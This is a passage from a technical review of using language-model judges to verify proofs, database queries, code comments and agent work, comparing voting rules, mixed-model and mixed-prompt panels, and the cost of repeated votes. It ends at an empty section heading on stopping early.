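Huang and colleagues' results are favourable and the ones here unfavourable mostly because the goals differ. Their progressive procedure improved GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 but raised its false rejections from about 8% to 14%. If 5% of the proofs were correct, the procedure would cut the number of reviews per correct proof from 7.7 to 4.5. For an expert with little time and many candidates, that is worth the extra false rejections. A 10% cap on false rejections, however, would rule out the procedure but still allow a single vote.

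Errors in the human grades account for some of the difference. The corrected false rejection rate of about 8% would satisfy a 10% cap but not a 5% one.

Both groups agree that a veto works well for GPT-5-mini on Hard2Verify, but they disagree about other material. Official Putnam solutions are often terse, and research proofs leave a good deal to the reader, so a verifier may object to gaps that an expert would fill without noticing. If it does, q, the chance that a single vote accepts a proof, will be well below 1 for some correct proofs, and a rule that lets any of sixteen votes veto will reject most of them. A developer can check for this before choosing a rule by having the verifier vote repeatedly on a few dozen proofs known to be correct and counting how many receive even one rejection.

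## Experiments with panels of different models and prompts

Panels are meant to correct errors that a single verifier would repeat across votes. A verifier that rejects a terse but correct proof will probably reject it again, but a different model, or the same model with different instructions, may accept it. However, panels of different models have seldom done much better than their best member alone. Panels of specialised prompts have done better than repeated runs of a single prompt, but the main evidence for this comes from one study of proofs.

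### What a second voter adds

Suppose half of the wrong proofs contain an algebra slip and the other half leave out a case. Prompt A accepts a proof with a slip 20% of the time and one with a missing case 80% of the time, while prompt B does the reverse. Each prompt accepts half of the wrong proofs. If both votes must accept a proof for it to pass, two votes from prompt A pass (0.2² + 0.8²)/2 = 34% of the wrong proofs, while one vote from each prompt passes 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%.

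In general, the share of wrong items that both prompts accept is

F_A × F_B + Cov(q_A, q_B)

The covariance measures how much the two acceptance probabilities vary together across wrong items. For two votes from the same prompt, it equals the variance of q. If two prompts have the same F and the same variance, their covariance cannot exceed that variance, so under unanimous acceptance a mixed pair never accepts more wrong items than a repeated pair. The same formula applies to correct items, so the mixed pair never accepts more of those either. Mixing therefore improves balanced accuracy only if it lowers the acceptance rate for wrong items by more than it lowers the rate for correct ones.

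Some prompt changes alter a judge's verdicts much more than others. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 questions at temperature 0, using eight versions of the instructions. Rerunning the default version unchanged altered the outcome on 21.2% of questions. The rate was 6.7 percentage points higher when the prompt told the model to put accuracy first, and 28.2 points higher when it asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions. Neither figure shows whether the new verdicts were better. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) adds that a judge can become more consistent across repeated calls while becoming less consistent across reworded prompts, so developers have to measure the two separately.

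### Panels of small models

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of replacing one large judge with several small ones. Their panel had three members from different developers: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. In one set of tests, each member judged whether an answer matched a reference answer, and the panel returned the most common verdict. The table shows the verdicts' agreement with human ones, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

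| Questions | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets and cost seven to eight times less. Most of that advantage came from the small models being good at this task, since the panel was never more than 0.014 ahead of its best member. GPT-4's prompt also lowered its results, and its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725 when it was instructed not to overthink. The panel more clearly helped by diluting each judge's bias towards its own answers. On one dataset, each contestant that also served as a judge received its most inflated score from itself. Verga and colleagues left mathematics and the choice of panel members to later work.

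Later experiments have mostly compared panels with their best member, and the panels have generally done worse. In Kohli's tests of nine models on sentence pairs, the panel was right on 72.0% of items in one dataset, against 71.8% for the best single judge, but on 77.7% against 84.2% in a second and 88.7% against 91.2% in a third. Shu's seven-model panel scored 82.4% on code, against 87.2% for its best judge. These comparisons slightly favour the single judge, because the researchers needed the correct answers to identify the best one.

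Choosing the strongest models may not make a better panel, because they share more of their mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tests GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two responses. Each model was right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, and their majority vote was right on 93.3%. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Frontier models from different developers were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models were (0.40). The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07.

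Weak judges can therefore be useful on a panel. Adding five small models, which averaged about 66% accuracy, to a panel of six frontier models raised its majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on that dataset, and from 67.3% to 71.3% on another. But on the first dataset, the three best frontier models did better without them. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models from a pool and replaced up to two members with models that ranked 15th or lower for accuracy. Panel accuracy rose in all eight cases, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

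### Three cheap models on 1,000 graded proofs

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested a panel of three open-weight models on all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench. Each model read the problem, a reference solution and the candidate proof, then gave a mark of 0, 1, 6 or 7. A proof passed with 6 or more, so almost correct proofs counted as correct. Grayzel chose models with opposite biases, as Gemma-4-31B marks too generously and DeepSeek-V4-Flash too harshly.

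The TNRs in the table follow from the published precision, TPR and base rate (34.1% of the proofs were correct).

| Verifier | Precision | TPR | TNR | Agreement with human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.716 | 0.889 | 0.818 | 0.842 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.904 | 0.873 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.640 | 0.953 | 0.722 | 0.801 |
| Majority (2 of 3) | 0.744 | 0.912 | 0.838 | 0.863 |
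| Unanimous acceptance | 0.855 | 0.777 | 0.932 | 0.879 |

Unanimity rejected about 62 more wrong proofs than majority rule, but also about 46 more correct ones. Its overall agreement was 1.6 points higher than majority rule's and 0.6 points higher than that of DeepSeek alone, but both differences are within sampling error. Overall agreement also favours a strict rule here, because two thirds of the proofs were wrong. On balanced accuracy, majority rule scored higher (0.875) than DeepSeek (0.858) or unanimity (0.854).

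The three models shared many mistakes although they came from different developers. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted about 3 of the 659 wrong proofs, but all three accepted the same 45. The marking scale explains part of this, since human graders had given 32 of the 45 a mark of 4 or 5. The models could not give those marks and had to choose between 1 and 6.

Grayzel noticed the advantage of unanimity while analysing the results, and so predicted, before grading the 600 proofs not yet used for exploration, that unanimity would win on them too. Instead, unanimity and majority rule tied, each agreeing with the human graders on 87.3% of the proofs, while DeepSeek alone agreed on 87.8%. The trade-off between precision and TPR did replicate, with unanimity having a precision of 0.861 and a TPR of 0.783, and majority rule 0.776 and 0.923. Requiring only DeepSeek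 and GPT-OSS to accept gave the same error counts as unanimity, so Gemma's veto made no difference on these proofs.

The trade-off appeared again on ProofBench, a separate set of 435 graded proofs, where unanimity had a precision of 0.887 and a TPR of 0.585, compared with 0.786 and 0.819 for majority rule. But Gemma went from the worst model to the best, and DeepSeek went from best to worst because it now accepted only 61% of correct proofs. The majority vote agreed with the graders on 91.3% of proofs, and Gemma agreed with them on 90.3%. The change in ranking is a better argument for a panel than the panel's average accuracy, because someone who had picked DeepSeek for its results on IMO-GradingBench would have chosen badly for ProofBench, whereas the majority vote did reasonably well on both.

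Grayzel also compared the panel with repeated votes by running each model again on 200 of the proofs. The table shows agreement with human verdicts. The panel's figures are averages over four runs.

| Voters | One vote, on average | Majority of 3 | Unanimous acceptance by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, repeated | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.895 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, repeated | 0.851 | 0.847 | 0.888 |
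| Gemma-4-31B, repeated | 0.810 | 0.824 | 0.849 |
| Panel of all three | – | 0.874 | 0.902 |

A majority vote over three DeepSeek runs did as well as the unanimous panel. The panel did better than repeated runs of either other model, though GPT-OSS under unanimity came within 1.4 points, or about three proofs. Unanimity helped the two lenient models most, because it removed proofs that passed by luck in a single run.

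### What the cheap panel cost

The original comparison with frontier models used one run on the same 200 proofs. The costs are what the routing service OpenRouter charged in May 2026.

| Verifier | Agreement with human verdicts | Cost of grading 200 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.875 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.860 | $0.70 |
| Majority of the three cheap models | 0.855 | $1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.855 | $32.45 |
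| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 0.840 | $28.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default reasoning | 0.840 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.795 | $0.71 |

The panel matched Opus 4.7 at about a nineteenth of the cost, but GPT-OSS alone did at least as well as the panel at a fifth of the panel's cost. Allowing for sampling error, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek and the panel were each at most five percentage points worse than either frontier model, and may have been better. GPT-OSS's score of 0.875 was the best of its four runs, which averaged 0.851, but the conclusion also holds with the averages. Gemini did no better with four times as much reasoning.

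These results apply to verifiers that have a reference solution. Comparing a proof with a known solution is easier than judging it without one, and Grayzel suggests this is why the small models caught up with the frontier ones. When Naik and colleagues gave models only the problem and the proof, the small ones were less accurate.

### One model with specialised prompts

Naik and colleagues tested two frontier models (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and four smaller open-weight models (GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B). Averaged over three datasets and three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini at low reasoning effort. The models differed more in self-consistency, the share of proofs on which three repeated verdicts agreed. The smaller models were up to about 25 percentage points behind the frontier models, and the most consistent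 smaller model was 7.6 points behind the least consistent frontier configuration. More reasoning effort made every model more consistent.

The small models' weakness was almost entirely in accepting flawed proofs. On average they did this 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models, while the two groups' average rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Naik and colleagues read some of GPT-OSS-120B's false acceptances and found that the model commonly either repeated the flawed argument and approved it, or supplied a missing argument itself and then accepted the proof as if its author had included that argument.

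To find out whether the models could detect these errors at all, Naik and colleagues ran an automated search for better prompts:

1. They took 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, 140 of them wrong. GPT-5 Mini, which could see a correct proof and the marking scheme, described the error in each wrong one.
2. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and revised a set of general prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. The aim was that for every wrong proof, at least one prompt should lead the model to the error.
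3. A separate call to GPT-OSS-120B checked that the objection matched the described error, so that a prompt could not succeed by rejecting everything.

The search produced twelve prompts that together found 137 of the 140 errors. The strictest prompt alone found 108. One prompt tells the model to look for counterexamples to every lemma in the proof. Another asks the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair requires real changes, which makes use of the model's tendency to fill gaps. Without retuning, the same twelve prompts found 137 of the errors with GPT-OSS-20B and 90 with Qwen3.5-35B.

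Giving each of these prompts a veto would have rejected far too many correct proofs, since some prompts rejected up to 37% of them on their own. Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search for the set of prompts and the vote threshold with the highest balanced accuracy. After 30 rounds, they tested the best candidates on 400 proofs and kept the one that performed best. It uses twelve votes: five from a general grading prompt and one from each of seven specialised prompts. The specialised prompts include checks of individual steps, the use of theorems, and whether the proof proves what the problem asked. A proof is accepted if at least 8 of the 12 votes accept it.

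The panel of prompts raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench from 75.5% to 85.2%, and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the panel accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones. That was the lowest rate of false rejections in the comparison, but GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort accepted only 5% of flawed proofs. The IMO-GradingBench figures are probably a little optimistic because the set includes the 200 proofs used in the search. The search used only GPT-OSS-120B, so the gains for the Qwen models are good evidence that the prompts do not depend on the quirks of one model.

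Naik and colleagues also tried two simpler alternatives with GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-35B. Merging all the prompts into one long prompt and asking once did about as well as an ordinary prompt. Repeating the best single prompt twelve times did worse than the mixed panel on both balanced accuracy and self-consistency, even though they chose the repeated prompt's threshold after seeing the results. This second comparison is the most direct evidence that different prompts can be better than repeats, but it doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because the search had optimised the mixed prompts to work together.

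The difference in self-consistency has a simple mathematical explanation. If vote i accepts a proof with probability qᵢ, and q̄ is the average over k votes, the variance of the number of acceptances is

k × q̄(1 − q̄) − Σ(qᵢ − q̄)²

The second term is zero for repeats of one prompt and grows as the prompts differ more. If each of twelve repeats accepts the proof with probability q = 2/3, the vote reaches the threshold of 8 acceptances about 63% of the time, so three runs of the whole vote give the same verdict only 30% of the time. If eight prompts always accept the proof and four always reject it, the average acceptance rate is also 2/3, but the verdict never changes.

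Other experiments with varied prompts have been less encouraging. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, five small models each compared pairs of responses in two ways, by choosing the better one directly and by scoring both first. On the main dataset, judges that used the same method were no more correlated than judges that used different methods. These prompts varied how the model reported its opinion, whereas Naik and colleagues varied which errors it was told to look for.

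Varying the prompt also helps little if the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, had models predict from screenshots which of two web page designs had won a real test with customers. Judges with different models or prompts agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.74 to 0.88) but hardly at all with the actual winners (about 0.2). In a follow-up, all 31 unanimous predictions that were compared with an earlier run matched it, but the full set of 33 was no more accurate than chance.

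### Unanimous committees on database queries

A strict panel is most attractive where a false acceptance does lasting damage, such as when a faulty database query silently corrupts a company's figures. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda had six open-weight models each write one database query for each of 82 questions about an online shop, giving 492 queries. They ran each query on ten different databases and counted it as correct only if its results matched those of a human-written query on all ten. The same six models then judged the queries, with one vote each at temperature 0. Ullah and Serwadda tested all 63 possible committees of one to six members, and a committee accepted a query only if every member voted for it.

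Ullah and Serwadda scored each committee by Youden's J, the TPR minus the false acceptance rate. The results by committee size were:

- **One member:** Some judges accepted nearly every correct query but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best J was just under 0.4.
- **Two or three members:** The best committees still accepted nearly all correct queries and brought false acceptances below about 60%, so J rose slightly.
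- **Four or five members:** False acceptances became low for almost every committee, but so did the number of correct queries accepted. J varied less between committees.
- **Six members:** The single committee of this size continued the same trend.

The choice of models mattered as much as the size of the committee. Committees with both GPT-OSS models were often among the best of their size, while those with Gemma 3 27B or Code Llama 34B tended to be near the bottom. A weak judge is a particular problem under unanimity because the other members cannot outvote it. If it rejects correct and wrong queries at similar rates, the harm from its vetoes roughly cancels the benefit.

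The best committee also depended on which model wrote the queries. GPT-OSS-120B alone had a J above 0.8 on Code Llama's queries, about twice its overall figure. Code Llama had a J of about zero on its own queries, so its judgements of them were about as good as chance. Ullah and Serwadda advise teams that generate their queries with one model to test the committee on that model's output.

The rankings are less certain than one would expect from the number of queries, because five of the six models answered almost all the questions correctly. There were therefore few wrong queries, and most must have come from Code Llama. For the stronger models, a false acceptance rate may depend on a handful of queries. The experiment also did not include majority voting or repeated votes, so it cannot show whether a mixed committee is better than several votes from GPT-OSS-120B.

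### Judges that accept almost everything

Sometimes most members of a panel are so lenient that a majority vote rarely rejects anything. *Beyond Consensus*, by Jain and colleagues, tests 14 models as judges of comments on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The same models wrote the comments, and human experts labelled the comments from six of them as valid or invalid. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected under 25% of the invalid ones. Overall accuracy didn't reveal this leniency, because only about 7.6% of the comments were invalid.

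With majority rule, the panel rejected only 19.2% of invalid comments. Jain and colleagues then had the panel reject a comment if at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid. With no missing votes, this is the same as requiring at least 11 judges to call a comment valid. The change raised the TNR to 30.9% and kept the TPR at 95.5%. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four using the human labels, so a new panel would need its own labelled comments to set the number.

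The aim was to estimate what share of a model's comments were valid. The minority veto's largest error in this estimate was 2.8 percentage points, against 4.8 for majority rule on the same repaired data. It was still a weak filter, since about 94.4% of the comments it accepted were valid, compared with 92.4% before filtering. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone rejected 53.5% of invalid comments, far more than the panel did, but it also rejected 16.2% of valid ones. Because valid comments were so common, it made about twice as many total errors as the minority veto.

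A stricter threshold requiring all 14 judges to accept a comment would have discarded about 42% of the valid comments. It would also have missed more than a quarter of the invalid ones, which no judge rejected and no vote threshold could therefore catch. If each judge had independently caught 20% of invalid comments, all 14 would have missed only about 4% of them (0.8¹⁴).

Jain and colleagues therefore corrected for the judges' leniency directly instead of voting. If a share g of a model's comments is valid, a judge that accepts a share T of valid comments and a share F of invalid ones will accept gT + (1 − g)F of them overall. They estimated T and F from labelled comments from other models, then used the observed share of accepted comments to estimate g. One judge is not enough in practice, because with T = 0.96 and F = 0.75, an error of one percentage point in the observed share shifts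 the estimate by almost five. Fitting all 14 judges together, with labelled comments from five models, reduced the largest error to 1.2 percentage points. This method estimates how many of a model's comments are invalid, but it cannot identify which ones.

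## Recorded votes on answers, rubrics and text pairs: where extra votes stop helping

Each extra vote takes another model call, so many experiments compare one vote with only one or two larger vote counts. Storing, say, nine votes on each item makes it possible to compare many counts without new calls, by working out what a majority vote among three, five or seven of them would have decided. In most studies of this kind, majority voting brings small gains within three to five votes, and a few judges get worse.

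### Reusing stored votes

Suppose an item has five stored votes and three of them are right. A single vote drawn at random from the five is right 60% of the time. Seven of the ten possible sets of three votes have a correct majority, so the item scores 70% at three votes, and it scores 100% at five. Averaging these scores over all items gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy for each number of votes. The items are the same each time, so differences in accuracy cannot come from easier or harder material.

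Yi Liu's proof about J votes implies that the stored votes cannot show what happens at higher vote counts. The estimate is also noisiest at the largest count the votes cover, because each item gives only one verdict there.

The method needs independently sampled votes. Yi Liu deliberately broke this condition on 128 school maths problems by copying each of three fresh answers three times, as a cache might. The first two answers then always agreed, so the two-vote method predicted that voting would change nothing, but accuracy at higher vote counts differed from that prediction by up to 0.78 percentage points.

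Researchers could also use stored accept-or-reject votes to test unanimity, but the studies below report only majority or most-common-answer voting.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, put multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 many times and took the most common answer. On school physics questions and on 500 factual claims, accuracy rose with the number of calls and then fell. Extra calls helped on questions where the right answer was the model's most likely answer and hurt on the others. For one claim, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so a vote over many calls was almost certain to be wrong.

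Chen and colleagues analyse a simple case with two possible answers. A share α of the questions is easy, with a chance p₁ above one half that one call is right, and the rest are hard, with a chance p₂ below one half. If p₁ + p₂ is above 1, the easy questions are further from one half and settle sooner, so accuracy rises and then falls, provided that the first two extra votes help. It peaks at about

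K* = 2 × ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

For the earlier mixture of 60% of items at 0.8 and 40% at 0.3, this gives 5.96, and five and seven votes do in fact differ by less than 0.01 percentage points. (The printed theorem has some of the conditions on α the wrong way round, but the paper's simulations agree with the version given here.)

A vote among several answers can pick the right one even when it gets less than half the votes. If the right answer gets 40% and two wrong answers get 30% each, the right answer wins. A verifier chooses only between accept and reject, so if each verdict has a 40% chance of being right, the majority verdict will be wrong in the long run. Yi Liu measured the difference on 496 school maths problems, with nine answers to each from Qwen3-14B. A single answer was right 91.9% of the time. The most common of the nine answers was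 right on about 93.2% of problems, while more than half of the nine were right on only 92.7%.

### Checking agents' work against rubrics

Developers often grade AI agents' long outputs, such as research reports and records of coding sessions, against rubrics. Each rubric states one requirement, for example that the agent must read a file before editing it. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge whether an output meets a rubric. Their benchmark has 1,615 such decisions about research reports and 843 about coding sessions, which average 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4% of them, and the researchers rechecked the rest.

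Six models judged about a fifth of the items nine times each at temperature 1. The score is balanced accuracy, calculated for each of four rubric categories and then averaged. The table shows how many points majority voting added over a single vote on the coding sessions.

| Votes | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.1 | Seed 2.0 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
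| 3 | +3.3 | +2.3 | +1.7 | +1.1 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| 5 | +4.3 | +3.0 | +2.0 | +1.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 7 | +4.5 | +3.0 | +2.1 | +2.1 | +0.4 | −1.3 |
| 9 | +4.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.8 | +0.6 | −3.6 |

On research reports, no judge gained more than 1.2 points at any count.

To explain the decline in GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy, Peng and colleagues divided its coding decisions into two groups. On 80.2% of rubrics, more than half of its nine votes were right, and majority accuracy on this group reached 99.6% with seven votes. On the other 19.8%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 6.5% with three, 4.4% with five, 2.4% with seven and 0% with nine. Extra votes make the majority more likely to match the model's most frequent answer, which is right in the first group and wrong in the second. Accuracy on the first group soon approaches 100% while accuracy on the second keeps falling, so overall accuracy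 can rise and then fall.

Part of this pattern is inevitable, because the same nine votes determine both the groups and the results. A rubric with at most four right votes out of nine always has a wrong nine-vote majority. Even if the judge tossed a fair coin for each vote, the lower group would be right 36% of the time with one vote and never with nine.

The 10.5% is more informative, since it is far below the 36% that coin tosses would give. The published percentages fit a set of 177 coding rubrics with 35 in the lower group, distributed as follows:

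| Right votes out of nine | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rubrics | 21 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

GPT-OSS-120B gave the same wrong verdict all nine times on each of 21 rubrics (12% of the total), so majority voting cannot correct those errors. Yagubyan recommends 10 to 20 votes where confidence matters, and perhaps 50 for borderline comparisons in high-stakes decisions. That advice concerns repeatability, and since the verdicts on these 21 rubrics never varied, one vote on each would be enough by that measure.

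The late fall in the score is much weaker evidence. Going from seven votes to nine can change the verdict only on rubrics where four or five of the nine votes are correct. The percentages imply three rubrics with four correct votes and two with five, and plain accuracy fell only from 80.4% to 80.2%. The reported score fell by 2.3 points because it gives some rubrics far more weight than others. Only about 17% of the coding rubrics in the benchmark are unmet, and the planning category has 19 rubrics in this subset. If planning rubrics are unmet at the same rate, about three are unmet, and each is worth about 4 points of the final score. A met rubric in one of the two largest categories is worth about 0.2 points. The other judges' gains come from the same small set of rubrics, so they may also depend on a few rubrics where the vote was close.

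For the two weakest judges, rewording the prompt had a larger effect than voting. When instructed to accept only explicit and complete compliance, GPT-OSS-120B gained 8.5 points on coding and Qwen3.5-27B gained 11.8, which suggests that both had been too lenient. Kimi K2.6 lost 9.2 points with the same prompt.

A different judge might also catch errors that repeated votes miss. On coding sessions, the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 20.6% on average. Peng and colleagues did not test a panel, though, and earlier panels of strong models have often failed to beat their best member.

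### Eight judges on maths and science answers

Iyengar's measurements in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* use verdicts that Saad-Falcon and colleagues published with *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025). Llama-3.1-70B wrote 100 answers to each of 500 maths questions (MATH-500) and 646 graduate-level science questions (GPQA), and eight language models judged each answer. Iyengar treats each vote as the verdict of a judge picked at random from the eight, so the results describe a mixed panel rather than repeated votes by one model. An answer's q is the share of judges that accept it, and nine votes approximate the majority opinion of the eight.

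On MATH-500, going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance rate from 0.931 to 0.955 for correct answers and from 0.507 to 0.534 for wrong ones. About 78% of the answers were correct, so for every 1,000 answers, nine votes let through about 19 more correct ones and 6 more wrong ones. Precision fell slightly, from 86.7% to 86.4%. The judges shared many mistakes, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

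These figures combine all the questions. When each question is scored separately, nine votes gave lower precision than one vote on 61% of them, but average precision was about 0.72 in both cases.

Verified success is the share of questions where the system submits a correct answer, which is what matters to a user. In these tests the system generates several answers and submits one at random from those that pass the vote. On MATH-500, nine votes changed verified success by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

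On GPQA, by contrast, nine votes cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of correct ones by 7%. Precision rose on 86% of questions, from 0.569 to 0.638 on average. The next table compares the measured gain in verified success, in percentage points, with two forecasts that Iyengar made from a labelled sample of other questions.

| Answers generated per question | Measured gain | Forecast from pooled rates | Forecast from question-by-question rates |
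|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.2 | +3.7 | +1.2 |
| 16 | +3.3 | +7.3 | +3.3 |
| 64 | +4.8 | +10.0 | +4.6 |

The pooled forecast assumes that the judges behave the same way on every question, and it overstates the larger gains about twofold. The judges' acceptance rates for both correct and wrong answers varied with the question's difficulty. Iyengar found the same link in a model that judges software patches, where the model was more lenient on easy problems.

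For example, suppose half of the answers are to easy questions, where 80% are correct and the judges accept 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. The other half are to hard questions, where 20% are correct and the judges accept 40% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Most correct answers come from easy questions and most wrong ones from hard questions, so the pooled rates are T = 0.8 and F = 0.3. The gap between these rates is 50 percentage points, but it is only 20 points within either kind of question. If all the answers in each group had the same q, the pooled rates would imply that a large majority vote makes no errors, but the actual vote would accept every answer to an easy question and reject every answer to a hard one.

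### Pairs of texts and legal documents

In Yi Liu's main experiments, three small models judged whether two questions ask the same thing (QQP) and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). Each model judged 8,192 examples of each task, five times at each of three temperatures. Across the 18 combinations of model, task and temperature, using five votes changed accuracy by −0.10 to +2.57 percentage points. The table shows some of these combinations and the correlation between two votes being right.

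| Task and model | Temperature | One vote (% right) | Correlation | Gain from 3 votes | Gain from 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP, Llama 3.1-8B | 0.2 | 65.3 | 0.87 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| QQP, Llama 3.1-8B | 1.0 | 62.2 | 0.43 | +1.47 | +1.92 |
| QQP, Llama 3.1-8B | 2.0 | 60.2 | 0.23 | +1.73 | +2.57 |
| QNLI, Phi-4-mini | 0.2 | 83.0 | 0.87 | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| QNLI, Phi-4-mini | 2.0 | 80.2 | 0.52 | +1.34 | +1.98 |
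| QNLI, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 84.2 | 0.98 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| QNLI, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 | 83.9 | 0.87 | +0.05 | +0.14 |

Voting improved accuracy most where a high temperature had made single votes worse. On QQP, Llama was right about 62.7% of the time with five votes at temperature 2, still below its 65.3% with one vote at temperature 0.2. Similarly, on QNLI, Phi at temperature 2 trailed low-temperature Llama by 0.86 points with one vote and led it by 1.04 with five, but a single low-temperature vote from Phi was more accurate than either.

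These data also test the bounds that Yi Liu calculates from two votes per example. All three-vote and five-vote accuracies fell within their 95% intervals, but this is a weak test because the intervals came from two of the same five votes. The intervals were often too wide to show whether voting helps. For Llama on QQP at temperature 1, the interval for three votes ran from 56.9% to 71.0%. A single forecast that assumes normally distributed difficulty was more useful, with an average error of about 0.2 percentage points.

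When Phi judged with randomly varied wording, two votes per example implied that three votes would yield a gain of at least 0.72 points. Adding a third vote on 1,024 of the examples showed a gain of 4.65 points. As in the similar test with Llama, the guarantee held, but the guaranteed minimum was far below the measured gain.

Two studies of other material found equally small effects. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) uses a model to judge whether a transcript means the same as the original speech. A majority vote over three judgements raised the correlation with human scores from 0.854 to 0.863, and a vote over five gave a slightly lower correlation than a vote over three.

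*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) re-analyses stored answers about legal documents from four models. On 30 test targets, a majority of three identical calls changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 points. A majority of three answers from different test conditions raised accuracy by 0.19 to 1.11 points. But on 93 other targets, the same method lowered accuracy by 1.02 points for one model and 0.65 for another, and raised it by 0.36 for a third.

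## What votes cost, and how stopping early reduces it

Extra votes often improve accuracy only slightly, so the compute they use matters. A system can save much of that compute by stopping as soon as the remaining votes could not change the verdict. The savings depend on the voting rule, the mix of correct and wrong items, and whether the calls run one at a time.

### Calls, tokens, dollars and delay

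The simplest measure of cost is the number of model calls. It works for comparing voting rules that share a model and a prompt, but not for comparing a short check with a long one. Huang and colleagues therefore count equivalent output tokens:

equivalent tokens = output tokens + input tokens / 8

Equivalent tokens are output tokens plus one-eighth of input tokens, because an output token costs about eight times as much as an input token with GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For Gemini 3 models, the fraction is one-sixth. GPT-5-mini's equivalent tokens cost about $2 per million, so checking a proof by progressive verification costs 1.4 cents, or 2.4 times as much as a single vote.

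Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, count computing operations instead, assuming two per model parameter for each output token and leaving out the input. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tests several measures, each multiplying output tokens by the number of parameters raised to a power. A power of 1 represents computation, 0.7 resembles commercial prices, and 0.5 resembles the delay when larger models run on more chips. The choice of power can change which plan looks best. On a set of programming problems, always using the strongest model was the best plan at powers up to 0.5 but lost 0.9 percentage points at higher powers.

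Running calls in parallel reduces delay but not the number of tokens. Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, timed votes of 16 calls. Stopping once the result was certain cut the request time by 26–37% when calls ran one after another and by 10–22% when they ran in batches of four. Sending all 16 at once was faster still, but it made all 16 calls every time.

### Cached input

The model rereads the same item for each vote, and many providers charge less for input that their servers have recently processed. Suppose an input token normally costs an eighth as much as an output token, cached input costs a tenth of the normal input price, and each vote on a proof uses 2,000 input tokens and 2,700 output tokens. Twelve votes then cost as much as 32,925 output tokens with caching and 35,400 without it. The saving is only 7% because most of the cost is for the model's reasoning, which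 is billed as output. Huang and colleagues' twelve votes with GPT-5-mini cost almost exactly twelve times as much as one, which suggests that their figures don't include this discount.

Caching saves much more on long items, such as the 49,400-token coding sessions in Peng and colleagues' benchmark. If a judge writes 1,000 tokens per vote, nine votes on a session use about 64,600 equivalent tokens without caching and 20,100 with it. With caching, nine votes therefore use only 2.8 times as many equivalent tokens as one.

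Calls get the discount only if they start with identical text, so a panel of prompts should put the item first and the specialised instructions after it. Different models cannot share a cache. Votes sent at the same time may all cost full price because the server has not stored the shared text yet. Sending one vote slightly ahead of the others avoids this but adds a short delay.

### Stopping when the verdict is settled

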